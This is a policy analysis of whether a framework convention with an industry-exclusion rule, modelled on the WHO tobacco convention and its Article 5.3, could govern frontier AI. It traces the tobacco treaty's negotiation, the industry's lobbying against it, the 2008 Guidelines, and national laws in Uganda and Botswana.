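# Could a framework convention with conflict-of-interest rules govern frontier AI?

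## The proposal, its terms and the argument for it

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (the tobacco convention) is a treaty that commits governments to reduce smoking and to protect their tobacco policies from the tobacco industry's interests. States adopted it through the WHO in 2003, and it came into force in 2005. By March 2026 it had 183 parties, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. It is a possible model for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) through a broad treaty that also keeps AI companies out of writing the rules.

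Such a treaty would copy two features of the tobacco convention, its broad framework and its exclusion of industry from policymaking. The framework approach already has advocates in AI policy. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most tractable and appropriate instrument for AI, provided it contains some firm obligations from the start. Excluding the companies would break with current practice. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, involved 68 representatives of civil society and industry in negotiating its own AI treaty. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft (Council of Europe, 2026). A health ministry that followed the tobacco rules would refuse such a partnership with a cigarette maker. Chinese companies take part in such work too. The World Internet Conference's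 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which argues for a system centred on the UN, lists people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax among its contributors.

Villalobos and Maas also complain that many proposals for AI institutions rest on superficial analogies with existing ones, and that this encourages copying features that do not fit. The same complaint applies to the tobacco analogy unless its steps are explicit and its terms are clearly defined.

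### The treaty terms

A treaty is a written agreement by which states create legal rights and duties among themselves. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, international law applies basically the same rules whether the document is called a "convention", a "charter" or an "agreement", so long as the states meant to bind themselves. "Convention" now usually means a formal treaty open to many states. States often call a document a "declaration" because they do not want to be bound by it.

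A framework convention is a treaty that sets objectives and broad commitments, such as to "take measures" or develop policies, creates bodies to continue the work, and leaves most detailed rules to later agreements. The commitments are vague but binding once the convention is in force. Villalobos and Maas contrast this with a piecemeal approach, in which states regulate one isolated issue without setting up a way to negotiate further agreements. In a hybrid approach, states regulate in detail whatever they already agree on and postpone the rest. The tobacco convention appears to be a hybrid. The text published by WHO (2003) includes a general duty to maintain a tobacco control strategy, but it also gives each party three years to bring in rules on packaging and health warnings, and five years to act against advertising.

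A protocol is a later treaty that adds specific duties to a framework convention. The UN guide uses the ozone treaties as its example. States agreed the Vienna Convention, which set general objectives, in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer in 1987. A state that joins the parent convention is not bound by a protocol unless it separately ratifies or accedes to it. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) makes this point about human rights treaties, and the same is true of the tobacco convention.

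A party to a treaty is a state, or a body such as the EU, that is legally bound by the treaty because it has ratified or acceded to it. Signing alone does not normally bind a state. After signing, the state does whatever its own law requires, which may include a vote in parliament, and then consents to be bound by ratifying. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal result, so a treaty can have more parties than signatories, as the tobacco convention does. *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry, gives the number of signatories as 168.

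The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the regular meeting at which the parties to a convention make decisions. Bettcher's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* explains that the tobacco COP meets every two years to review how governments are carrying out the convention, and that it may adopt protocols, guidelines, annexes and amendments. Guidelines are the COP's recommendations for fulfilling duties already in the convention, and states do not ratify them. The tobacco parties have adopted eight sets of guidelines, all by consensus, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2026).

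Article 8 of the tobacco convention obliges countries that have ratified it to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor public places, but it does not spell out what a law on cafés should contain. The COP adopts guidelines with definitions and the main elements of such a law. A country's parliament then passes one, and a café owner takes the ashtrays off the tables to comply. The owner deals only with the national law, never directly with the treaty.

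Now suppose someone sells smuggled cigarettes on the pavement outside. The convention has a general article on illicit trade, and the parties later negotiated a protocol with more detailed duties. Those detailed duties bind only countries that have also ratified the protocol, so if this country has ratified the convention alone, it owes only the general duty.

### Conflict of interest, opposed interests and capture

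People use "conflict of interest" loosely, for problems that call for different remedies. Strictly, it means that someone with a public duty also has a private interest that could influence how they carry out that duty. An official who drafts safety tests for AI models has a conflict of interest if they own shares in a company whose models must pass those tests. This is true even if the official is scrupulous and the tests are excellent, because the conflict comes from the official's position rather than their conduct. This kind of conflict is fairly easy to deal with, because the official can sell the shares, declare them, or step aside from the decision (recusal).

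The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that established the UN's scientific panel on AI, addresses conflicts of this personal kind by requiring candidates for the panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Under a disclosure rule like this, people with such interests can take part if they declare them.

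An industry and the public have opposed interests when what profits the industry works against a public goal, whoever the individuals are. A cigarette company earns more when more people smoke, which a health ministry is trying to prevent. Replacing every executive with a more honest one would not change this, and neither would a declaration of interests, since everybody already knows the interest. In 2008 the parties to the tobacco convention adopted guidelines on Article 5.3, which covers protecting policy from the industry. The first principle is that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health policy. The natural remedy is an exclusion rule, which stops an industry and those acting for it from helping to make the policy that governs it. The guidelines also recommend that governments avoid conflicts of interest among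 their own officials, which is a separate problem but easily confused with opposed interests.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. For example, an agency that licenses chemical plants might recruit its inspectors from the industry. If they depend on the firms for data and hope to work for them again, the agency might after ten years treat a late licence as more serious than a leak. This could happen even if no inspector owned shares in the firms. The inspectors' ties would not by themselves prove capture, because the proof would have to come from the agency's decisions. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the UN panel's first report for including no declarations of its members' interests. They said that the omission was not evidence of capture but was a good reason to ask for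 the declarations.

A government that confuses these problems may choose a rule that has no effect. A ministry whose officials hold no shares and have no ties to any company will have an empty register of interests, even if it lets the industry draft its regulations.

### International AI governance in late 2026

Governments have discussed AI a great deal but made few binding commitments, and no treaty limits frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists high-level summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India; such summits produce declarations without legal force. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, after the United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).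 In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, including industry, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI. Governments disagree even about the UN's role as a place for discussion. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming that role, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The only regional convention, the Council of Europe's, was not yet in force in October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*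 showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU. Talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The argument in six premises

The argument that states could govern frontier AI through a framework convention with an exclusion rule depends on the following premises.

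1. An exclusion rule lowers industry influence in practice. This is a claim about conduct. A ministry can adopt a rule against private meetings with an industry and go on holding them, or the industry can stay away and send others. Consultants advised Philip Morris International to influence the drafting of the tobacco convention through governments that had tobacco interests of their own, as Tobacco Tactics recounts. Evidence that a government has a rule is therefore not enough. The premise needs evidence that influence fell.

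2. A framework convention can yield specific rules in time. "In time" has to mean early enough to affect the thing the rules are about, and for frontier AI that could be a short period. The rules need not all come from protocols, since guidelines can add detail and so can the text of the convention itself. The Philip Morris consultants, for their part, expected later protocols to hurt the company more than the convention would. Villalobos and Maas are more guarded: they favour a framework convention for AI but think many earlier ones turned out to be ineffective.

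3. AI companies' interests are opposed to public safety strongly enough to justify special treatment. Some opposition is ordinary. Most regulated firms would like cheaper rules, and governments consult banks and airlines regardless. The premise is that frontier developers, the companies and other bodies that train frontier AI, stand to gain so much from acting against public safety that disclosure and recusal will not do. It does not have to be as stark a conflict as the one over cigarettes. How stark it has to be is partly a question of judgement, and two people who agree on all the facts about the companies could still answer it differently.

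4. Governments can write good AI rules without the companies at the table. Being away from the table is compatible with handing over information. Article 10 of the tobacco convention requires parties to make manufacturers tell governments what is in their products, and an AI treaty could demand test results in the same way. The premise is that officials and independent experts could turn such material into rules that work. The difficulty is that much of the evidence starts with the developers. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel warned against developers assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on evidence from developers.

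5. The states that host frontier developers would join and comply. A treaty binds only its parties, so a convention without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. Joining and complying are separate hurdles. A government can sign and never ratify, or ratify and then leave the duties unenforced, and a government that sees its AI companies as a national asset has reasons to do either.

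6. Drafters can word the rule so that it catches the right people. The tobacco convention defines the industry in a single line, as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers of tobacco products. For frontier AI the companies that train the models are the obvious starting point. It is less clear what to do about a cloud provider that rents them computers, an investor, or a university laboratory that works on a developer's grant. Then there are third parties: associations, consultancies, think tanks or charities that advance an industry's interests without being part of it. A narrow definition lets a company send its think tank instead, and a wide one may shut out researchers whom governments need.

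The premises support different parts of the conclusion. Any framework convention on frontier AI would need specific rules in time (premise 2) and the participation of the host states (premise 5), whether or not it addressed industry influence. The other four premises support the exclusion rule. If one of those four were false, states could still have a convention, perhaps with a disclosure rule instead. But if the host states stayed out, the wording of the exclusion rule would hardly matter. The premises can also conflict, because the governments hosting the companies may not accept a rule strict enough to reduce the companies' influence.

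## How the tobacco convention was negotiated

The tobacco convention took about twelve years to go from academic proposal to binding law. Negotiators spent little of that time on Article 5.3, the clause about the industry.

### From an academic paper to a mandate, 1993–2000

WHO's constitution allows its member states to adopt treaties on health, but they did not use that power for more than four decades. In 1993 the lawyer Allyn Taylor published an article calling on WHO to use legal mechanisms to reach its health goals, as Judith Mackay, a WHO policy adviser, later recalled. Taylor and Ruth Roemer, a professor of health law, decided to apply the idea to tobacco. In 1995 they put several options to WHO and recommended a framework convention with protocols. Some WHO officials resisted at first, according to *Origins of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control* (Roemer, Taylor and Lariviere,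 2005).

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, voted in 1996 to develop the convention. It had passed resolutions on tobacco since 1970, but these had no legal force and made little difference to many governments, according to *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006). Gian Luca Burci's history of the convention for the UN (2020) describes the framework form as a compromise. WHO wanted a binding treaty, but states with large tobacco interests were unlikely to accept strict obligations straight away.

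Serious work on the convention began in 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general. She made tobacco one of her main projects and set May 2003 as the deadline for adopting the convention. *Balancing science and political economy* (Mukaigawara, Winters and colleagues, 2018) recounts that she also asked other UN organisations to leave the lead on tobacco to WHO, and that a task force of UN agencies followed in 1999. This helped because the tobacco companies hoped to raise objections through the UN's agriculture and trade bodies.

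Most national delegates came from health ministries and had never negotiated a treaty, so the Assembly first set up a working group, which met twice between October 1999 and March 2000 to identify the main legal issues. Burci thinks the working group helped delegates learn the process, but inexperience also led them to expect that they could negotiate several protocols alongside the convention, though they negotiated none.

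In 2000 a committee of experts that WHO had set up to study tobacco company documents reported that the companies had slowed and undermined tobacco control programmes around the world and had subverted WHO's own activities. (*New century*, an article that summarises the findings, gives the year as 2002, but the committee reported before the negotiations began.) WHO was judging its opponents, but the evidence came from their own files. People who wanted to keep the industry out of the talks could already argue that selling cigarettes and protecting health were opposed interests, and the report let them also point to what the companies had done to the organisation that would host the talks.

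WHO held its first public hearing on 12 and 13 October 2000. It received 514 written submissions and heard 144 organisations. By Assunta and Chapman's count, 80% of the oral testimonies supported strict controls and the industry's exclusion from the negotiations. Tobacco companies spoke too. Japan Tobacco used the words "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 11 times in arguing that governments should remain free to choose their own rules.

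### The six sessions, 2000–2003

About 170 states and the EU took part in at least one of the six negotiating sessions in Geneva. They worked by consensus, so a determined minority could delay a clause. The table gives the session dates and the number of delegates from five countries, as Assunta and Chapman report them.

| Session | Dates | Japan | Germany | United States | Russia | South Africa |
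|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–21 October 2000 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 April–5 May 2001 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 22–28 November 2001 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 3 |
| 4 | 18–23 March 2002 | 13 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 14–25 October 2002 | 18 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| 6 | 17–28 February 2003 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 5 |

After four sessions, negotiators had agreed on almost none of the draft's provisions. Burci attributes this partly to the health officials, who refused to weaken measures they considered essential, which let other delegations stall by making weak counterproposals. Regional groups, particularly the African states and the EU, had also settled on firm positions that they found hard to give up in bargaining.

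The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa, broke the deadlock in the summer of 2002 with his own draft, which became the only basis for discussion. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2002) and the American Lung Association called it "disappointingly weak" and said it reflected the approach of a small minority of countries, including the United States. At the fifth session, delegates held informal meetings on six disputed subjects: advertising, finance, illicit trade, liability, packaging, and trade and health. The chair issued a revised draft on 13 January 2003, according to his report to the Assembly (WHO, 2003).

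In the last two sessions, the health officials made what Burci calls "painful compromises" and gave up on a total ban on tobacco advertising. The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003, about two years and seven months after the first session. The convention needed 40 ratifications to come into force, which it did on 27 February 2005.

### What the tobacco companies did

Tobacco companies were worried about the convention from the start. One internal document called it an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business". Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, studied the campaign that followed. They reviewed more than 4,500 documents from an online library of material that companies had released because of litigation in the United States, and judged 1,366 relevant. They also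 reviewed 34 published studies.

They found 14 arguments that the industry used against the convention. Eight appear in the company documents:

- The convention would damage economies, especially where farmers grew tobacco.
- Smoking was a concern of rich countries, and WHO was neglecting the real needs of poor ones.
- The proposals broke trade agreements.
- WHO had no mandate to make such a treaty.
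- WHO was violating good governance by not consulting business.
- The treaty would infringe national sovereignty.
- Voluntary programmes by responsible companies were a better alternative.
- Other industries would be next.

The other six arguments come only from the published studies: that tobacco is a legal product, that rules should be flexible, that campaigners are extremists, that smoking is a personal freedom, that it does little harm, and that education is the way to stop young people smoking. The companies did not necessarily believe their arguments. British American Tobacco (BAT) went on questioning WHO's mandate even though two legal analyses it had commissioned acknowledged that WHO was competent to negotiate the convention.

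Weishaar and colleagues also list ten tactics, five of which they traced in the companies' files. The companies lobbied national delegations and politicians, hired scientists and other academics, recruited allies, demanded consultation, and placed articles in the press. Consultation would give them a seat in the discussions and let them take up time by requesting more evidence or an economic impact assessment. The remaining five, which come from earlier studies, were attacking campaign groups, intimidating officials with legal and economic threats, obstructing ratification, running roadshows to shift public opinion, and making manufacturing or policy deals with governments.

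Tobacco companies did much of their work against the convention through third parties. The International Tobacco Growers' Association presented itself as the voice of farmers, but tobacco companies had founded and funded it. A BAT manager wrote in 1999 that it was "supposed to be working for us at extreme arms length". Philip Morris publicly said it was broadly sympathetic to the convention while it looked for allies who could oppose the treaty more aggressively than it could.

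Consultants working for Philip Morris sorted governments into "lead states", "supporting states", "swing states" and "veto or agenda weakening states". Lead states were pushing for the treaty and veto states might block or dilute it, so the company could use the list to see where lobbying would be worthwhile. Philip Morris first identified Germany, Denmark, Turkey and France as potentially supportive of its position. After heavy lobbying, Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia turned out to be the most useful. Within governments, tobacco companies encouraged economic, trade and justice ministries to get involved so that health ministries would not decide policy alone. The companies thought this had worked in the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan.

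It is less clear whether the campaign changed the treaty. Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that the delaying tactics had been particularly successful, and they suggest that the industry's arguments may not have substantially undermined the convention. Most of the company documents they cite (84 of 119) came from BAT. None came from Japan Tobacco, which was outside the main US settlement and has released much less. The documents are therefore least informative about Japan Tobacco, even though its home government did the most to soften the text.

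### How Japan, Germany and the United States weakened the text

Japan's delegation grew from 7 people to 20, the largest at the final session. The US delegation also nearly doubled, so the change in whom Japan sent is more informative than the growth. Japan's first two delegations came mainly from the health ministry and included nobody from the finance ministry, which held the state's shares in Japan Tobacco. By the sixth session, the finance ministry had as many delegates as the health ministry. All three of Japan Tobacco's former chief executives had also been senior officials in the finance ministry or the tax agency, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* (He, Takeuchi and Yano, 2010).

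The draft at the first session would have banned terms such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets. Japan Tobacco, whose best-selling brands included Mild Seven, opposed a ban. The Japanese government proposed "appropriate measures" to ensure that the terms did not make a product seem less harmful. The final text requires parties to ensure that packaging does not create a false impression, but it says only that misleading terms "may include" words like "light" and "mild", so a government can still allow these words if it thinks they are not misleading.

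Assunta and Chapman found the same pattern across the negotiations. Japan used the word "appropriate" at least 34 times in its proposals and asked for deletions at least 35 times. "Appropriate" appears 62 times in the final text. These counts do not prove that Japan was responsible for the final wording, because other governments also proposed optional wording. Assunta also chaired the campaign alliance that had opposed Japan's proposals. Better evidence comes from a senior Japanese official who wrote, after the convention was adopted, that Japan would need no new legislation or budget to comply.

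A Japanese foreign ministry official defended the country's position, telling Assunta that without flexible wording many countries would have been unable to comply and would never have ratified. Japan was among the first 20 countries to ratify, in June 2004, and might have refused to join any stricter version. Public criticism also had some effect. Campaigners gave Japan more "Dirty Ashtray" awards than they gave any other country, and a former health ministry official recalled the delegation's shock when one group called Japan part of an "axis of evil".

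Germany's influence is harder to trace to a particular clause. Germany reportedly pressed European and Latin American countries to weaken the treaty, and BAT listed Germany among the "key countries" that could raise concerns. At WHO's hearings, the German Advertising Foundation argued that a comprehensive advertising ban would be unconstitutional. The final article requires a comprehensive ban but allows restrictions instead where a country's constitution rules a ban out. Weishaar and colleagues searched only for documents in English and German, which could make Germany look more important than, say, Russia or Turkey.

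The United States worked mainly on the legal terms. It led the opposition to a clause protecting tobacco measures from trade challenges, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Draft Text for International…*. Russia and Turkey also opposed giving the convention priority over trade agreements, and the final text does not do so. The United States also wanted to allow reservations, which let a government opt out of particular provisions of a treaty it joins. It failed because supporters of a strong treaty had already conceded so much that they insisted on banning reservations entirely. The United States signed in 2004 but has not ratified.

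Assunta and Chapman conclude that optional wording "seriously weakened" the convention. That is fair for labelling and liability, but the advertising clause became stronger during the negotiations. According to a paper in the records of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, WHO's draft of July 2000 offered two options on advertising, and neither included a complete ban. One prohibited advertising aimed at children and left governments to "regulate or prohibit" the rest. The other provided only for appropriate restrictions. The article that states adopted in 2003 was stronger than both, even with its exception for states whose constitutions did not allow a complete ban. Burci concludes that the final text vindicated those who had wanted a strong and comprehensive treaty.

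### How the industry clause was worded

The fullest account of how Article 5.3 changed is *Administering the Mark of Cain* (Jacob, 2018), by a critic who drew on his time in the US delegation between 2001 and 2003 and wrote with support from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. He quotes the chair's draft as saying that parties "shall avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry" when they set public health policies. *Towards global tobacco control*, a Down To Earth magazine report on a draft released during the negotiations, has "undue" instead of "harmful", so the adjective is uncertain. The final article requires parties to protect their tobacco control policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry in accordance with ...".

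Jacob explains the last phrase as a concession to the many delegations that thought the draft too strong, particularly those whose constitutions required open government and gave affected groups a right to take part. He does not say which delegation proposed the words. Japan may have done so, since it proposed "in accordance with national law" for the labelling clause, but Assunta and Chapman do not connect Japan with Article 5.3.

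The revision weakened the duty in some ways and strengthened it in others, though Jacob treats all of it as a softening. The new version covered only tobacco control, where the draft had covered public health policies in general, and national law now limited the duty. But the draft dealt only with harmful interference, so a government could have argued that a friendly meeting with a cigarette company harmed nobody. The final version deals with the industry's interests, which exist whether or not anybody has interfered.

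According to Jacob, negotiators never regarded Article 5.3 as a core obligation, held no separate meetings on its wording, and never suggested that it would bar the industry from policymaking altogether. The chair's report supports him on the meetings, because industry interference was not among the six disputed subjects that got informal meetings. Burci reads the finished article as a political statement that excludes the industry from direct input into governing the convention. Jacob's and Burci's accounts are compatible if the stricter meaning developed later, and the parties did adopt much more detailed guidelines in 2008. If the negotiators had expected those guidelines, some would probably have fought much harder over the article.

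### The conditions in 2000

Several conditions helped states agree on a tobacco treaty with an industry clause. One way to judge whether states could agree on a similar treaty for frontier AI is to check how many of those conditions hold for AI.

1. Scientists had settled the main question about harm decades earlier. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and official medical reports followed in the United Kingdom in 1962 and the United States in 1964. By 1967 the former US Surgeon General Luther Terry was telling an international conference that "the period of uncertainty is over", as Reubi and Berridge (2016), in *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, recount. In 1999 the World Bank dealt with the main economic objection as well, concluding that tobacco control would benefit most economies.

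2. The companies' internal documents were public. In 1998 a settlement with the state of Minnesota forced the major US companies and BAT to release millions of pages, and a settlement with 46 other states required them to put the documents online. Delegates did not have to guess what the companies said in private.

3. An international organisation had the legal power to make a treaty and a leader who wanted one. WHO's power was decades old by then, so Brundtland's election probably mattered more than the law did.

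4. Campaign groups had a single alliance. The Framework Convention Alliance briefed delegates, published a daily bulletin during the sessions and eventually included more than 500 organisations, according to Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*. Huber was its first director, but Jacob, who opposed many of its positions, also wrote that campaigners had "tremendous influence". Part of the reason was that some poor countries sent only one or two delegates and relied on the alliance for free legal advice. Governments had helped to create this influence, since they funded WHO to support the formation of the alliance, as *State Support* points out.

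5. A large group of developing countries wanted strong rules. Huber and Arendt-Manning list India, Thailand, the Pacific and Caribbean islands and the whole of Africa, with Canada and New Zealand alongside them. The group was less solid than that suggests. Assunta and Chapman cite a company document from 2000 that puts India, Malawi and Zimbabwe among the countries asking for a broad, general treaty. Even so, it was large enough to stop the tobacco-producing states from dictating the text.

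6. Health ministries led most delegations. Jacob considers this a defect, because officials who had lost arguments at home could use a treaty to win them abroad. Whatever one thinks of that, the people at the table mostly had no responsibility for the industry's profits, jobs or exports.

7. Governments had already tried many of the measures. Rich countries had been introducing tobacco controls since the 1960s, and smoking had generally fallen there. The negotiators could draw on existing laws for advertising and health warnings, although some ideas were still new. Huber and Arendt-Manning recall that in 2000 no country had comprehensive smoke-free laws.

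8. Most of the measures worked within a single country. A government that bans cigarette advertising or smoking in restaurants protects its own population even if its neighbours do nothing. Jacob observes that willing countries could have enacted virtually every provision without a treaty, so a country that joined did not have to wait for the United States, Japan or any other large producer.

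## What the tobacco convention requires governments to do about the industry

The industry clause that came out of these negotiations, Article 5.3, is one sentence long. When "setting and implementing" tobacco control policies, parties "shall act to protect" them from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", "in accordance with national law". Most of what people associate with Article 5.3, such as the advice to avoid meetings with cigarette companies, comes from documents that the parties or individual governments wrote later.

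### The words of Article 5.3

The article places duties only on parties to the convention, so a cigarette company cannot breach it. But the article binds each state as a whole, so a trade minister can put the country in breach even without knowing about the convention.

The duty covers public health policies on tobacco control. Health warnings and smoking bans clearly count, and so do tobacco taxes, because the convention treats taxes as a way of reducing demand. Rules on the safety of machinery in a cigarette factory probably do not, because they are meant to prevent accidents rather than smoking. The duty applies to "implementing" policies as well as drafting laws, so it also covers inspections, licences and prosecutions.

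"Act to protect" means that a government has to do something. A ministry that has never considered the matter is not complying, even if no company has ever approached it. But the article specifies no particular measure. It does not mention meetings, donations or shareholdings, or require governments to exclude the industry. If a government adopted only a disclosure rule, critics would find it hard to prove from the article alone that this was too little.

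The phrase about national law lets each country protect its policies in a way that fits its legal system. If a constitution gives every affected business the right to comment on new regulations, the government can hear cigarette companies in public while refusing to meet them privately. But a government probably cannot escape the duty altogether by citing an unhelpful statute, because then "shall" would mean very little.

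### The 2008 Guidelines and their legal force

The best-known phrase about Article 5.3, the "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health, comes from the first principle of the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the convention's secretariat published under the name WHO FCTC, and not from the treaty itself. Even people who work on tobacco often attribute it to the treaty. Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022), in *Norms, rules and policy tools*, quote an Indian civil society official who described the irreconcilable conflict as the basic principle of the convention. The campaign group Corporate Accountability goes further in *Safeguarding public health from Big Tobacco*, claiming that the article, the Guidelines and the illicit-trade protocol together prohibit the industry "from having any role in policymaking". The article contains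 no such prohibition, and the Guidelines allow some contact.

Article 5.3 is binding, and a party that ignores it breaks the treaty. The Guidelines use "should" where the article uses "shall", and encourage parties to follow them "to the extent possible" under national law, so a party can reject a recommendation without necessarily breaching the treaty. Still, the parties adopted the Guidelines unanimously to help governments meet their obligations under the article, and a government that had followed none of them would struggle to explain how it was protecting its policies. The Guidelines also raise the possibility of a protocol on Article 5.3, but the parties have not negotiated one.

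According to Vichit-Vadakan's *A reflection on the experience of COP-3* (2009), many delegates expected the Guidelines to be the hardest item at the 2008 meeting. Vichit-Vadakan, who represented Thailand in the small group that negotiated them, thought much of the apparent disagreement came from unfamiliarity with the subject and fear of unknown consequences. The group's long discussions led to a stricter text.

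The first principle is based on the product, which is addictive, causes disease and death, and adds to poverty, rather than on the companies' conduct. The industry's history of subverting governments appears in the introduction as background. The remaining principles are that governments should be open and accountable when they deal with the industry, require the same of the industry, and not give companies incentives to start or run a business whose products are lethal.

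### What the Guidelines recommend

Eight general recommendations follow, divided into 34 specific ones. The table sorts most of them by subject.

| Subject | What governments should do | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary to regulate it and its products | Necessary contact may go ahead |
| Transparency | Hold necessary dealings in public, announce them and publish the records | "Whenever possible" |
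| Officials | Make officials declare and give up direct interests in the industry and refuse its gifts; keep its employees off committees and COP delegations | For political donations, full disclosure is an alternative to a ban |
| Partnerships and voluntary codes | Refuse joint schemes, donations, voluntary agreements, and laws or codes that the industry has drafted | Payments that the law, a settlement or an enforceable agreement requires |
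| Company information | Make companies report on production, market share, marketing, revenue, lobbying and donations; punish false reports | Trade secrets and legally confidential information |
| State-owned companies | Treat them like any other tobacco company; separate their management from tobacco control | The body that manages the state's shares may hold them |

Under the rest, governments should teach officials and the public about the industry's tactics, refuse it tax breaks, and stop it from using charity as publicity. The measures also apply, "as appropriate", to third parties.

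The Guidelines' recommendations on officials cover both conflicts of interest and opposed interests. An official who owns tobacco shares can sell them and keep their post, but a tobacco company's employee should not sit on an advisory committee, even if they fully declare their employment. For people who leave government for the industry, the Guidelines recommend only that governments require them to inform their former institution if they plan to take such a job within a set period. They do not recommend forbidding the move.

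A government that keeps companies out of policymaking still needs to know what they are doing, so the Guidelines recommend requiring them to report their activities. Since 2016, France has required tobacco companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying, which consultants they hire and any benefits they give to officials, with fines of up to €45,000, according to the *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025). The handbook is published by the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control (GGTC), which helps governments and campaigners resist the industry. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot always check the French figures and that companies often hide their spending behind third parties.

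State ownership creates a different difficulty because the government both regulates cigarettes and makes them. Thailand owns a tobacco company, but a 2012 cabinet decision bars the government and its officials from accepting the company's donations, policy drafts or invitations to study visits. The health ministry also leaves the company out of its meetings on tobacco policy.

The Guidelines limit contact with the industry to what is "strictly necessary" but never define the term. An inspector has to enter a factory, and a regulator may have to ask how a new product works, but no official needs to attend a company's dinner. Under Canada's guidance, GGTC reports, federal officials decide less clear cases by considering whether a meeting could advance the industry's interests, whether it could look like a partnership, and whether a letter would do instead. If a meeting goes ahead, at least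 two officials attend, they listen without discussing policy, and the government publishes a summary. British guidance lets the chair stop a meeting that breaks the rules.

### Uganda and Botswana put the article into law

Uganda's *Tobacco Control Act* (2015) turns much of this advice into binding rules. Anyone who contributes, or may contribute, to tobacco control policy must avoid contact with the industry unless it is strictly necessary for effective regulation, and records of the contact must be open to the public. The Act bans partnerships, voluntary agreements, industry contributions and tax privileges. It counts tax, trade and agriculture among the policies related to tobacco control, so other ministries cannot easily claim that the rules concern only health officials. It is also stricter than the Guidelines on job moves, requiring people to wait two years before moving from the industry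 into tobacco policy, or from government into the industry.

The Act's penalties are uneven. For an illegal partnership, contribution or privilege, the court can only undo the arrangement or confiscate the money. Breaking the conflict-of-interest rules can bring a fine, prison or both. The official consolidated text sets five years as the minimum prison term, but GGTC reports five years as the maximum. The part of the Act on industry interference sets no penalty for an unnecessary or secret meeting, probably the easiest offence for officials to commit.

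The consolidated text also defines the industry oddly. The part on interference covers only manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers. The parts on the national tobacco committee and on enforcement use a wider definition that includes people who work on behalf of these companies. This may be a renumbering error, since the wider definition would be most useful against lobbying. Read literally, though, the text would let a minister meet a cigarette company's consultant without breaking the limit on contact.

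British American Tobacco's Ugandan company challenged the Tobacco Control Act, including four of its provisions on interference. The Constitutional Court dismissed the case in May 2019, according to Nile Post's *Court blasts BAT Uganda as petition against Tobacco Control Act is thrown out* (2019). The Act was still in effect in April 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Legislation by Country/Jurisdiction*.

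Botswana's Tobacco Control Act of 2021 fills some of the gaps. According to GGTC, the law applies to public bodies at every level and bans the industry from offering contributions and public bodies from accepting them. It lists favours that governments may not give the industry, including subsidies, loans and research grants, and bans the industry's political donations. Any necessary meeting with the industry requires written notice, an agenda and minutes that the public can see. A first offence involving a partnership, contribution, incentive or political donation can bring a fine of up to a million pula (about US$73,000) and five years in prison, and the maximum doubles for a repeat offence.

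### Norms, rules and tools

Even under a strict law, an official may not know what to do when a cigarette company calls. Ralston and colleagues explain this gap by treating Article 5.3 as a policy instrument made up of norms, rules and policy tools. Norms are shared ideas about proper conduct. The two norms here are that the industry's interests fundamentally conflict with public health, and that governments should therefore protect health policymaking from the industry. Rules turn these ideas into instructions, such as to meet companies only when strictly necessary. Policy tools are the practical means of following the instructions, such as a code of conduct or a procedure for deciding whether a meeting is necessary.

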